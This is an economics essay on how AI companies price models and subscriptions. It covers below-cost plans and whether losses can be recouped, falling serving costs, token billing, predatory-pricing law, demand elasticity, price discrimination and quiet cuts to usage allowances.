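Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out or weaken rivals, then charging more once they have gone. A $20 plan that costs $60 to serve could reflect any of the four practices, so the price alone doesn't identify predation. A better test is whether the loss would still make sense if every rival stayed in business, which it can for every practice except predatory pricing.

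Cross-subsidies are fragile when the customers who pay for them can leave. In the earlier example of a $200 plan, ninety light users cost $100 each to serve and ten heavy users cost $1,000 each. A rival could offer the light users a plan with a low usage limit for $120 and still earn $20 on each. If all ninety left, the original company would collect $2,000 from the heavy users and spend $10,000 serving them.

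### The argument for early losses

The business case for selling below cost has four premises:

1. A low price wins users who would otherwise have chosen a rival or gone without.
2. Those users stay, or supply data that is worth the loss.
3. Serving them becomes cheaper.
4. Later revenue repays the early losses.

The premises can partly substitute for one another. If costs fall far enough, the company never has to raise its price, and if users are unlikely to leave, it can raise its price even if costs don't fall.

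A low price attracts some buyers. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes businesses turning to Chinese developers as fees at American companies rose. But buyers don't always choose the most generous offer. OpenAI's $200 plan included more use than Anthropic's in June, yet *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post critical of the industry's finances, notes that business adoption of OpenAI had recently been flat while Anthropic's had soared. This is only weak evidence against the premise that low prices win customers, because many businesses pay by the token, so subscription allowances don't apply to them.

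Low prices can also increase usage without attracting more users. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by the number of tokens they used and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. On a flat plan, such usage adds to the developer's costs. The next section covers demand elasticity, which is how much buyers respond to price.

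### How fast costs fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study of falling AI costs by the research group Epoch AI. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

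The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology push the price down. If so, part of the measured decline comes from shrinking profit margins. This matters for the business case because smaller margins don't make subscribers cheaper to serve.

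Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate the causes, they compared only open-weight models, to limit the effect of competition on margins, and removed the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to more efficient algorithms. Cheaper hardware also lowers serving costs, so the full fall in costs should be somewhat faster than threefold.

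In a comment on the Epoch AI article, a reader, Nils Lehr, asked whether investors' subsidies explain part of the price fall. They could, but only if the subsidies grew. A company that always charged half its costs would show the same rate of price decline as one that always charged double. If sellers moved over three years from charging four times their serving cost to charging half of it, that eightfold change would halve prices each year. Costs would still have to fall 6.5-fold a year to produce the full 13-fold annual decline.

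A bigger problem is that the Epoch AI study holds performance fixed, whereas subscribers usually expect the latest model. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 without holding performance fixed. Du divided the models into three tiers by price and fitted each tier with a curve that falls by a constant percentage a year. The title refers to Moore's law, which Du takes to mean that prices halve every two years. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in prices that the fitted curve explains.

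| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Prices in the sample | Time for the price to halve | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 0.19 |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 0.31 |
| Flagship | over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 0.03 |

Prices fell steeply for cheap models, but time explains almost none of the variation among flagships, so the 3.59-year figure has little meaning. The flagship result comes partly from the method, because a flagship that drops below $5 moves into the mid tier, and the flagship sample can therefore never contain a very large price cut. Under this rule, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at $4, is a mid-tier model. Du also applies the rule inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the start of the typical mid-tier decline.

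Du argues that high flagship prices reflect market power more than cost. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek then offered a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. According to Du, no company could have offered that price profitably if reasoning were inherently expensive. Du assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price but doesn't show it.

Better data support the idea that the prices of new models stay fairly high. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed each month. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models appeared, and there was no decline from January to July 2026. New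 models usually launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so buyers mostly got better models for similar money.

Epoch AI's 13-fold reduction is for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's 40% is an average over models of every quality, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu says that the paper's per-task data can't test Epoch AI's result, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on its list of cheapest options. A buyer who needs the same work done every year and keeps switching to the cheapest suitable model should get a reduction much larger than 40%, but a subscriber who always wants the best model may get none.

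### A subscriber who pays $20 and costs $60

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and initially costs $60 a month to serve. If the cost falls smoothly by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches $20 after 12 × ln 3 / ln *g* months. If it falls 13-fold each year, this takes about five months, by which time the company has lost about $84. The company recovers that loss about eight months later.

| Yearly fall in the cost of serving this subscriber | Months until cost equals price | Loss by then | Months until the company has recovered the loss |
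|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 5 | $84 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 12 | $197 | 31 |
| 40% | 26 | $423 | 66 |
| None | never | $480 every year | never |

The 13-fold case is a good investment if subscribers usually stay for more than a year. The 40% case requires them to stay five and a half years at an unchanged price, which is a long time in a market where the best model changes every few months. The figures leave out interest and the cost of subscribers who cancel early, so real companies would need subscribers to stay even longer.

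The bottom row can apply even if the technology improves quickly. If tokens become 13 times cheaper and the subscriber uses 13 times as many, serving them still costs $60. Coding agents make such growth in use plausible, and newer models can use more tokens on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the computing cost of using advanced models will remain a burden. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that reinforcement learning, a major training method, makes new tasks possible largely because models learn to make good use of longer outputs. But it expects the cost of any given capability to keep falling quickly.

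A company can control the cost somewhat by tightening limits or sending easy questions to a small model, but its rivals' costs are falling too. If one company leaves its $20 plan unchanged and keeps the savings, another can offer a better model or a larger allowance for the same $20. Competition can keep the cost near $60 even if the listed price never changes. The Epoch AI study measured what buyers paid, so it is evidence that sellers have passed on most of their savings. This weakens the case for recoupment, the recovery of early losses through later profits.

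### Whether users stay

A subsidy is easier to recover if customers face high switching costs, meaning the money, time and risk of changing supplier. These costs vary a lot. A programmer can sometimes change models by editing a line of code, but a company that relies on the output will want to retest its prompts and may need a new security review. Someone who uses a chatbot at home may have years of saved conversations, but can try a competitor for free in a minute.

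Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices fall so quickly. Anthropic's prospectus suggests the same is true of business customers. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that contracts behind much of the company's revenue let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Meanwhile, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and must pay for much of it whether or not customers use it.

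Anthropic increasingly offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It would have less reason to do this if customers already found it hard to leave. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, equal to 2% of its computing commitments. The two sums may cover different periods, and most customers without contracts will probably keep buying. Still, Anthropic can't count on existing customers to accept a large price rise.

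The data users provide could justify a subsidy even if they later leave. For example, records of people correcting a coding agent may be useful for training the next one. But in the $20 example, a subscriber's data would have to be worth $40 a month to cover the loss. Light users are cheap to serve and make a wide variety of requests, so the first few questions from many people probably provide more valuable data per dollar than an agent running all night for one subscriber. Data is therefore a better reason to offer a limited free tier than generous $200 plans.

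### The move to token billing in 2026

In 2026 several companies stopped offering flat prices for some of the heaviest uses, which partly tests what users do when a subsidy ends. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, and moved that use to pay-as-you-go. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

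GitHub Copilot made a larger change, replacing its fixed-price model with usage-based billing. The journalist Ed Zitron reported in April, from leaked Microsoft documents, that Copilot's weekly running costs had nearly doubled since January. Microsoft paused new sign-ups for its individual and student plans, and Neowin's *It's official* (2026) described the fixed-price model as unsustainable. GitHub announced in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing* (2026) that from 1 June every plan would include monthly credits, which users would spend at each model's listed API rates. Customers on paid plans could buy more when the credits ran out.

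Some programmers were angry, and *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, a French news article, reports that some of them used up a month's credits in a day. But GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff that June was the best month in the company's history and that usage had surged, according to IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026). Fedorov gave no figures. June was also the first month of the promotional credits, which gave Business customers 58% more usage than they would have from September and Enterprise customers 79% more. June's results are therefore weaker evidence that customers accept token billing than a strong September would be.

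GitHub does not seem to have lacked demand in September. In *Upcoming changes to GitHub Copilot policies and billing*, GitHub (2026) said it would start reopening sign-ups that month for business customers who pay by card or PayPal, with stricter vetting and advance payment for each seat. Microsoft has since extended metering to other products. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026) reports that new licences for Microsoft's office assistant bought through partner companies come with usage billing switched on from 1 December.

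Moving from a flat plan to token billing can sharply raise a heavy user's bill. *AI's Affordability Crisis* quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token prices in May. If its usage stayed the same and serving costs a quarter of list price, Anthropic had been spending $1.75 for every dollar the company paid. Under token billing, the company would pay $7 for the same use. Even if it then cut its usage by three quarters, it would still pay 75% more than it did on the flat plan.

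Employers responded mostly by limiting spending. Landymore reports that Uber capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month. Readers' comments on *AI's Affordability Crisis* quote reports of a $300 monthly limit at the software company Red Hat and a $200 weekly limit at Tesla, which doesn't apply to test versions of models from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. These caps show that there is a limit to what buyers will pay, but they are still high compared with subscription prices. An Uber employee who reached the cap would bring in 75 times as much revenue as a $20-a-month subscriber, at token prices that probably exceed the cost of serving the model.

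Customers did not leave in numbers large enough to make the early subsidies a clear mistake. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, after many businesses had moved to token billing, though the company was also cutting its token prices at the time. Anthropic and GitHub have shown that they can end a subsidy and keep growing, but not that they can charge extra to recover their earlier losses. That is harder because customers can compare the new price with a rival's.

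### When low prices break competition law

Courts want to stop companies from using low prices to destroy their rivals, but they don't want to punish ordinary price cuts. Areeda and Turner, two Harvard law professors, proposed an influential test in *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (1975). Under their test, a company with monopoly power would generally break the law if it charged less than its short-run marginal cost. At such a price, the company loses money on sales it could have declined, and an equally efficient rival can't match the price without losing money too.

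Accounts rarely show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner suggested using average variable cost, which is the costs that change with output divided by units sold. This average can be misleading for AI companies, whose marginal cost is far higher when their chips are fully in use.

The US Supreme Court added a second requirement in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker, accused Brown & Williamson of selling unbranded cigarettes at a loss to force up the price of Liggett's cheap brand. The Court said that a plaintiff must prove both that prices were below an appropriate measure of the defendant's costs and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. It didn't decide which measure of cost was appropriate, because both sides had accepted average variable cost.

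Liggett lost because it failed to show that Brown & Williamson was likely to recoup its losses. There was evidence that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months, but it had only about 12% of the cigarette market. It would have needed the other large manufacturers to keep their prices high too for years afterwards. An AI company accused of predation could make the same defence. If OpenAI drove out a smaller company, it would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google, and any of the three could undercut the others if they raised prices. Open-weight models make recoupment even harder, because other companies can keep hosting a model after its developer has gone bankrupt.

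European law is stricter about price but applies only to dominant companies. In *AKZO v Commission* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on price cuts that AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had offered flour mills after a small British rival, ECS, began competing with it in plastics. The court held that a dominant company that charges less than average variable cost is presumed to be abusing its position. If it charges more than that but less than average total cost, which includes fixed costs, it breaks the law only if the price is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

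The EU also doesn't require proof of recoupment. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2009 in a case about Wanadoo, a France Télécom subsidiary that had sold broadband below cost while the market was growing quickly. Wanadoo's strategy closely resembled the business case for cheap AI subscriptions, and an American court might have allowed it.

The choice of cost measure often decides these cases. The invented company from the first section sells a unit for $10. Its average serving cost is $6, including $2 for electricity, and its full cost is $14. The $10 price passes the American test because it is above any plausible measure of variable cost. But it is below total cost, so in Europe a dominant company that charged it as part of a plan to eliminate a rival would break the law.

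Whether the half-price batch rate of $5 is too low depends on how the company pays for its chips. If it rents them by the hour, the rent varies with output, so average variable cost is close to $6 and the price is too low. If it has committed to pay for the chips for years whether or not it uses them, the rent is a fixed cost, so average variable cost is close to $2 and the price is well above it. Anthropic buys computing in both ways, so lawyers could dispute its variable costs.

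A case against Anthropic's business as a whole would probably fail anyway, because the plaintiff couldn't show that it sells below cost. Herrera and Kahn report that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue, which would explain the 85% margin in The Information's headline. A plaintiff would do better to target a single product, such as the $200 subscription, but would then have to persuade a court that this plan was a separate market, or at least that the losses on it harmed competition in a larger one.

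In Europe, a predatory pricing case would also have to prove dominance. Under the *AKZO* judgment, a market share of 50% is evidence of dominance unless there are exceptional circumstances. Du estimates from indirect data that OpenAI's share of the market for model services fell from 65% to 34% in three years. A regulator could find a higher share in a narrower market, such as consumer chatbots. On the available evidence, today's low prices look much more like expensive competition for customers than unlawful predation.

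### What subsidized users gain and risk

Prices below cost benefit users because investors pay part of their bill. If no company recoups its losses, users keep the whole benefit. In *Brooke Group*, the Supreme Court said that unsuccessful predation is in general "a boon to consumers." Cheap access also lets people find out what the models are good for before they commit much money. A later section discusses whether fairness requires free access.

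Selling below cost usually benefits users less than it costs investors. If a subscriber values a plan at $35, pays $20 and costs $60 to serve, the subscriber gains $15 and the investors lose $40. The loss exceeds the gain by $25 because serving the subscriber costs $25 more than the plan is worth to them. That extra cost could still be worthwhile if people who experiment with AI learn something that makes them more productive for years, but an employee who runs agents to climb a leaderboard is unlikely to learn anything that useful.

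The main objection is that people build on a price that won't last. Suppose a small firm spends $2,000 reorganizing its work around a $200-a-month plan that replaces $500 a month in other expenses. It saves $300 a month and expects to recover the $2,000 in about seven months. If the firm moves to token billing after four months and the same use costs $1,400 a month, the new process is no longer worth running. The firm has recovered only $1,200 of the $2,000, so it has lost $800. It may have lost more if it also let go of the people who used to do the work.

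Falling prices give the firm some protection. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of the same performance would fall to one seventh in about nine months, enough to cancel out a sevenfold price rise. At the rate Zhu found, this would take nearly four years. The firm is therefore much safer if its work needs only a fixed level of performance and it can switch to whichever model is cheapest. A firm that always needs the best model should budget for token prices from the start and treat any cheaper plan as temporary.

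Companies can reduce the risk by saying when a low price will end. Google and GitHub announced end dates for their introductory offers, so customers could plan for the increase. Subscribers on plans with undisclosed allowances may get no warning.

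## Charging buyers as much as they will pay

A company that wants to earn as much as possible from a model has to judge how many sales it would lose by charging more. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. People usually buy less when prices rise, so elasticity is usually negative. At an elasticity of −2, a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%.

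Suppose a company charges *p*, has a marginal cost of *c* and faces an elasticity of *e*. If it raises its price by 1%, it collects 1% of *p* more on every unit it still sells. It also loses |*e*|% of its sales, each of which earned *p* − *c*. At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss, so *p* = |*e*|(*p* − *c*). Rearranging gives the markup rule:

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/|*e*|

With an elasticity of −2, the company earns the most profit by charging twice its marginal cost (a 50% margin), and with an elasticity of −4, by charging a third more than marginal cost (a 25% margin). If a 1% price rise reduces sales by less than 1%, a higher price brings in more money, and the company can keep raising it until buyers become more sensitive to price.

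Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If that were its marginal cost and it had set prices to maximise immediate profit, the price elasticity of demand would be about −1.2. Either assumption could be wrong, because marginal cost is higher than average cost when its chips are running at capacity, and a company that wants to grow may charge less than the price that would earn the most today.

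### How much buyers respond to price

Comparing the prices and sales of different models gives a misleading elasticity, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, since differences in their prices can't be due to the quality of the model. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account.

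The researchers used 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each host sold. Without accounting for which model a host was selling, they estimated an elasticity of −0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is −1.11, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to −1.5. They used data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to study which models firms choose, not to estimate these elasticities.

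An elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly small for hosts selling an identical model. Under the markup rule, a host would charge ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when more than 20 hosts sell some of the models. The estimate is probably this small because it measures how buyers react within days. A developer may not notice a price rise this week but still move to another host next month. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers.

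Demirer and colleagues used the result to consider whether falling prices make people spend more on AI in total. They think this is unlikely in the short run. A buyer who leaves one host usually goes to another, so demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price than demand for a single host. They add that the long-run response could be much larger, because firms may take years to decide how much to use AI.

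The method doesn't work for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because their prices hardly vary. Open-weight models' prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with only 0.9% for closed models. Cloud companies that resell closed models nearly always charge the same price as the developer.

OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 are some evidence of how buyers respond to a leading developer's prices. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI discounted its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and its medium-sized one, Terra, from 27 July to 14 August. Daily use on OpenRouter rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra, and 1.1-fold for the flagship, Sol, which stayed at list price. During the same weeks, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6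 models* (2026).

If the discounts were the same size as the list-price cuts, the elasticities would be about −1.6 for Luna and −7.7 for Terra. The Terra figure is implausibly large. Either OpenRouter's customers got a discount of more than 20%, or use of the new model was growing quickly anyway. But most of the share OpenAI gained came from other developers, which suggests that a single company loses far more business by raising its price than the industry would if every company raised prices together.

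### Three ways to charge different prices

The markup rule gives one price for everyone. A company can earn more by charging buyers different amounts, and economists distinguish three ways of doing this.

With personal pricing (first-degree price discrimination), the company estimates what each buyer would pay and charges that amount. Negotiated contracts with large customers come closest to this, because sales staff can find out what a customer needs the model for and which alternatives it is considering. With group pricing (third-degree price discrimination), the company charges different prices to groups it can recognise, such as students or people in poorer countries. It applies the markup rule to each group separately, so the group that responds less to price pays more.

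Menu pricing (second-degree price discrimination) requires the least information about buyers. The company offers everybody the same set of versions at different prices, and buyers reveal something about themselves by what they choose. Most of the prices AI companies publish form such a menu, with small and large models, fast and slow service, and subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200. Some of the price differences reflect differences in cost. Half-price batch processing, for example, is price discrimination only to the extent that the discount is larger than what the company saves by running the job when it has spare chips.

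All three methods fail if people can buy the product at the low price and then use or resell it where the company meant to charge the high price. This is one way to understand Anthropic's decision in April to stop subscribers from running the agent tool OpenClaw on their plans, since a business could otherwise have bought agent work at a price intended for individuals.

### A seller who can't see what buyers would pay

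Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out the most profitable menu for a company with no competitors. In their model, each buyer has many tasks and knows how much an accurate result on each one is worth. The company knows how these values vary across buyers, but not any particular buyer's values. A buyer can get more accurate results by using more input tokens, more output tokens, or fine-tuning (training the AI model further on the buyer's own data). Each extra token improves accuracy less than the one before.

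A company could hardly design a menu around the value each buyer places on every task. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about how tokens produce accuracy, the seller needs to know only a single index θ for each buyer. In their main example, the index is the value of each task multiplied by the square root of the share of tasks that the buyer needs done. A law firm that needs a quarter of the possible tasks done and values each at 1 has the same index, 0.5, as a call centre that needs all of them done and values each at 0.5. The two would choose the same package of tokens, so the company doesn't need to tell them apart.

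Each buyer picks the package whose value to them most exceeds its price, or buys nothing if every package costs more than it is worth to them. If the company makes a cheap package more generous, buyers with a low index will pay a little more for it. But buyers with a high index can choose that package too, so the company has to reduce the price of their larger package to keep them from switching.

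The company therefore treats each buyer as if they valued the product less than they do. If *F*(θ) is the share of buyers with an index below θ, and *f*(θ) is the density of buyers at θ, the adjusted value is

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ)

The subtracted term is the revenue the company gives up on all buyers with values above θ. The company improves each package until the cost of a further improvement equals φ(θ), rather than the buyer's true value θ. If φ(θ) is negative, the company doesn't serve that buyer.

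In the example, the adjusted value is (3θ − 1)/2, so the company excludes everyone with an index below one third, which is 56% of the possible buyers. All of them would get more value from a few tokens than those tokens cost to produce, but selling to them would reduce what it could charge others. The table shows the result for three buyers, in the example's arbitrary units of money.

| Buyer's index | Tokens bought, compared with the efficient amount | Price per token | Upfront fee | Total payment | Share of payment left after serving costs |
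|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | – | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 25% | twice marginal cost | 0.08 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | marginal cost | 0.71 | 6.58 | 11% |

The efficient amount is what a buyer would choose if tokens were priced at their production cost. The top buyer gets that amount, because there is no higher buyer who might switch to that package. The middle buyer gets a quarter of it. The paper's abstract says that more intensive users face higher markups, but in the formulas the markup per token falls as the index rises. The company still earns nearly five times as much from the top buyer as from the middle one, through the upfront fee.

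*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann and colleagues, revised March 2026) describes the best menu as a set of spending commitments. A buyer pays a fee for a budget and then spends it on different types of token at marginal cost, so all the profit comes from the fee. Anthropic's contracts that offer lower token prices for a minimum spend look similar, although there is no sign that those prices are as low as marginal cost.

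The economic model assumes unlimited chips, so it ignores the delays that serving one buyer can cause another. It also assumes that buyers know what the AI model is worth to them, whereas many companies are still finding out. An AI developer that wants customers to experiment has a reason to make its cheap package more generous than the one on this menu.

### Charging for speed

Buyers also differ in how long they will wait. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) added this to the model. Serving requests in large batches is cheaper but slower, because the requests share the chip's memory. Unlike someone who needs 10,000 documents sorted by tomorrow, a programmer watching the screen will pay to avoid the delay.

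In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, a company offers a premium tier on faster chips and an economy tier on slower ones. If impatient buyers gain more from the upgrade than patient ones do, there are prices at which each group chooses the tier meant for it, without the company having to ask how patient they are. McDougall and Sankaralingam calibrated the model to clusters of two generations of Nvidia chips and tested 105 combinations of assumptions. Buyers chose the intended tier in 83% of the combinations, and in 96% of those with realistic values for the work.

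In a simulation of buyers, the company's profit was 26% to 66% higher with two tiers than with the best single tier. This gain depends on hardware costs being large relative to what each request is worth. If requests are very valuable and the faster chips cost only slightly more, everyone should get the faster chips, and one tier is enough.

Companies already charge different prices for different speeds. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Terra* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. It also lists a faster service, and a slower "Flex" service at half those prices. Speed is one of the more defensible reasons to charge people different amounts, because faster service uses more hardware per request.

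McDougall and Sankaralingam also found that the best price per task doesn't depend on how many tasks a customer has, which would justify a flat price per token. Bergemann and colleagues instead found that the best pricing includes quantity discounts. In practice, providers publish flat rates and negotiate discounts with their largest customers.

### Why a company might make its cheap version worse

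An AI company might have two possible customers, a firm that would pay up to $100 a month for its model and a student who would pay up to $15. Serving each customer costs $5 a month. The company earns $95 a month if it sells only to the firm at $100, but only $20 if it charges both customers $15.

It could instead offer a student version with some limits. Suppose the student still values this version at $15, and the firm values it at $40. If the company charges $15, the firm could buy the student version and be $25 better off, so it will pay at most $75 for the full version. The company would earn $70 from the firm and $10 from the student, a total of $80, which is less than it earns by ignoring the student.

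Now suppose the company makes the student version worse, so that the firm values it at $18 and the student at $12. If that version sells for $12, the firm would gain only $6 by switching to it, so the firm will pay up to $94 for the full version. The company earns $89 from the firm and $7 from the student, for a total of $96.

| What the company offers | Firm pays | Student pays | Company's profit | Total benefit, including customers' |
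|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version for the firm only | $100 | – | $95 | $95 |
| Student version that the firm values at $40 | $75 | $15 | $80 | $105 |
| Student version that the firm values at $18 | $94 | $12 | $96 | $102 |
| Different prices for the same model, if the company could tell them apart | $100 | $15 | $105 | $105 |

The company makes the student version worse only to make it unattractive to the firm. This saves no money, since the version still costs $5 to serve, and it wastes $3 of value to the student. But a rule against degraded versions wouldn't help the student here, because the company would go back to selling only to the firm. The firm would lose too, since without the cheap version it would pay $100 instead of $94.

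With *n* students for every firm, the better student version earns 70 + 10*n* and the worse one earns 89 + 7*n*, so the worse version is more profitable only when there are six or fewer students per firm. A company with hundreds of millions of individual users therefore has less reason to degrade its cheap plans than one that sells mostly to businesses.

If the company could remove something from the cheap version that only the firm cares about, so that the firm valued that version at $18 and the student still valued it at $15, the company would earn $102 and waste nothing. Administrative controls and very high usage limits are good candidates for removal. Making the model less accurate would be a poor choice because students also need correct answers.

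Cheap AI plans aren't necessarily degraded in this sense. A small model costs much less to serve than a large one, and a lower usage limit saves computing power. Evidence of deliberate degradation would be a restriction that saves the company nothing and that businesses would pay to remove. Restrictions meant to prevent harm are a separate issue, covered in a later section.

### The case for high margins

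The best-known reason for high margins is that developers need to recover training costs. To do so, they have to charge at least some buyers more than marginal cost, and economists have a standard answer for which buyers those should be.

The Ramsey rule, which the economist Frank Ramsey first worked out for taxes, spreads a fixed cost over different groups of buyers with the smallest loss of useful sales. When the groups' demands are independent of each other, it sets the margin for each group *i* as follows:

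(*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ = *k*/|*e*ᵢ|

The Ramsey rule multiplies the markup rule by a number *k* between 0 and 1, using the lowest *k* that covers the fixed cost. If *k* is 1, every group pays the price a monopolist would charge. Groups that respond least to price pay the highest margins, because raising their price drives away the fewest buyers.

Suppose serving a million tokens costs $6, businesses have an elasticity of −1.5 and individuals have one of −3. A monopolist would charge businesses $18 and individuals $9. If 60% of those margins, measured as a share of price, is enough to cover the training cost, *k* is 0.6, and the prices are $10 for businesses and $7.50 for individuals. Businesses pay more in both cases, so a price difference between groups doesn't show whether a company is recovering its costs or charging as much as it can.

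A company has no reason to keep to the lower prices that would cover its costs unless competitors or a regulator force it to. The rule also takes the fixed cost as given, but AI companies decide how much to spend on training, and a company that earns more can spend more on the next model. Its prices might then appear to only recover its costs, however high those prices were. The rule can also treat people unfairly. Someone may keep buying after a price rise because they are rich or have no alternative.

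High prices can also ration chips. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic arranges long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If demand jumps in the meantime, the company can buy expensive short-term capacity, tell some customers to wait, or raise prices. Raising prices leaves the chips to the customers who will pay the most, which is usually better than serving whoever sends requests first. But a wealthy company with a trivial task can outbid a charity with an important one. The need to ration also justifies high prices only while chips are short.

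High margins on some products can also subsidize cheap or free ones. In the student example, the cheap version needed no subsidy because the company earned $7 from it. When a cheap version loses money, high margins elsewhere can cover the loss, but they don't give the company a reason to offer that version.

### What high margins cost

When a price is above marginal cost, some people go without the model even though it is worth more to them than it would cost to serve them. For example, if the elasticity of demand is −1.5 at every price, a monopolist charges three times its marginal cost and sells only 19% of what it would sell at marginal cost. The lost sales are the least valuable ones, so the share of value lost is smaller than the share of use lost, but they may include most of the experiments through which people discover what a model can do.

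Customers who become dependent on one model also risk being charged high margins. As a firm's switching costs grow, its demand becomes less sensitive to price, so the most profitable price to charge it rises. The company hosting the model can also see how quickly the firm's usage is growing, which helps it negotiate the next contract.

The data from Demirer and colleagues are consistent with such dependence. In mid-2025, about half of the firms on Azure used a single model in a given month, and most of those that used several did more than 90% of their work with one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on rivals' models. Customers may have stayed because leaving was hard, or because they preferred Claude. The usage data don't show which, but Anthropic could raise prices without improving the model only if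 leaving was hard.

Menus and private contracts make it harder for buyers to judge whether they are getting a fair price. A small company can't find out what a larger competitor pays for the same tokens. Individual subscribers know the price but often don't know what they are buying.

### Price rises that don't appear in the price

A subscription becomes more expensive if the company keeps the fee the same but includes less. OpenAI advertised its $100 plan as having five times as much use as its $20 plan, and its $200 plan as having 20 times as much. The amount of use in the $20 plan therefore cost $20 on the $100 plan and $10 on the $200 plan. When OpenAI halved the allowance on the $200 plan, that $10 became $20, and the discount for buying more disappeared. Anthropic's current plans have the same proportions.

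Labels such as "5x" and "20x" don't guarantee a fixed amount of usage because, as Megalaa and colleagues point out, they compare a plan only with the same company's other plans. If a company halves the allowance on every plan, the "20x" label is still accurate. Unannounced changes to how fast one model uses up the allowance are even harder to notice, because they affect only some subscribers.

Sellers can also measure usage in a different unit. According to the research site AIMultiple, OpenAI stopped counting messages in its coding tool, Codex, in April 2026 and began counting usage in line with API token prices. Under such a system, someone who sends short questions may get more for the same fee, while someone who gives the tool long jobs gets less.

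Subscribers do have some influence. Megalaa and colleagues report that Anthropic has repeatedly withdrawn planned cuts to its usage limits after public criticism, partly because OpenAI was winning goodwill by resetting its users' limits early. Public criticism can only prevent cuts that people know about.

An API customer's bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the listed price per token. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a company that sets both a token price and a default amount of reasoning for each question. Users can accept the default, change it or leave. At $40 per million output tokens, an answer that uses 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents. If the default rises to 14,000 tokens, the answer costs 56 cents, which is 40% more even though the token price is the same.

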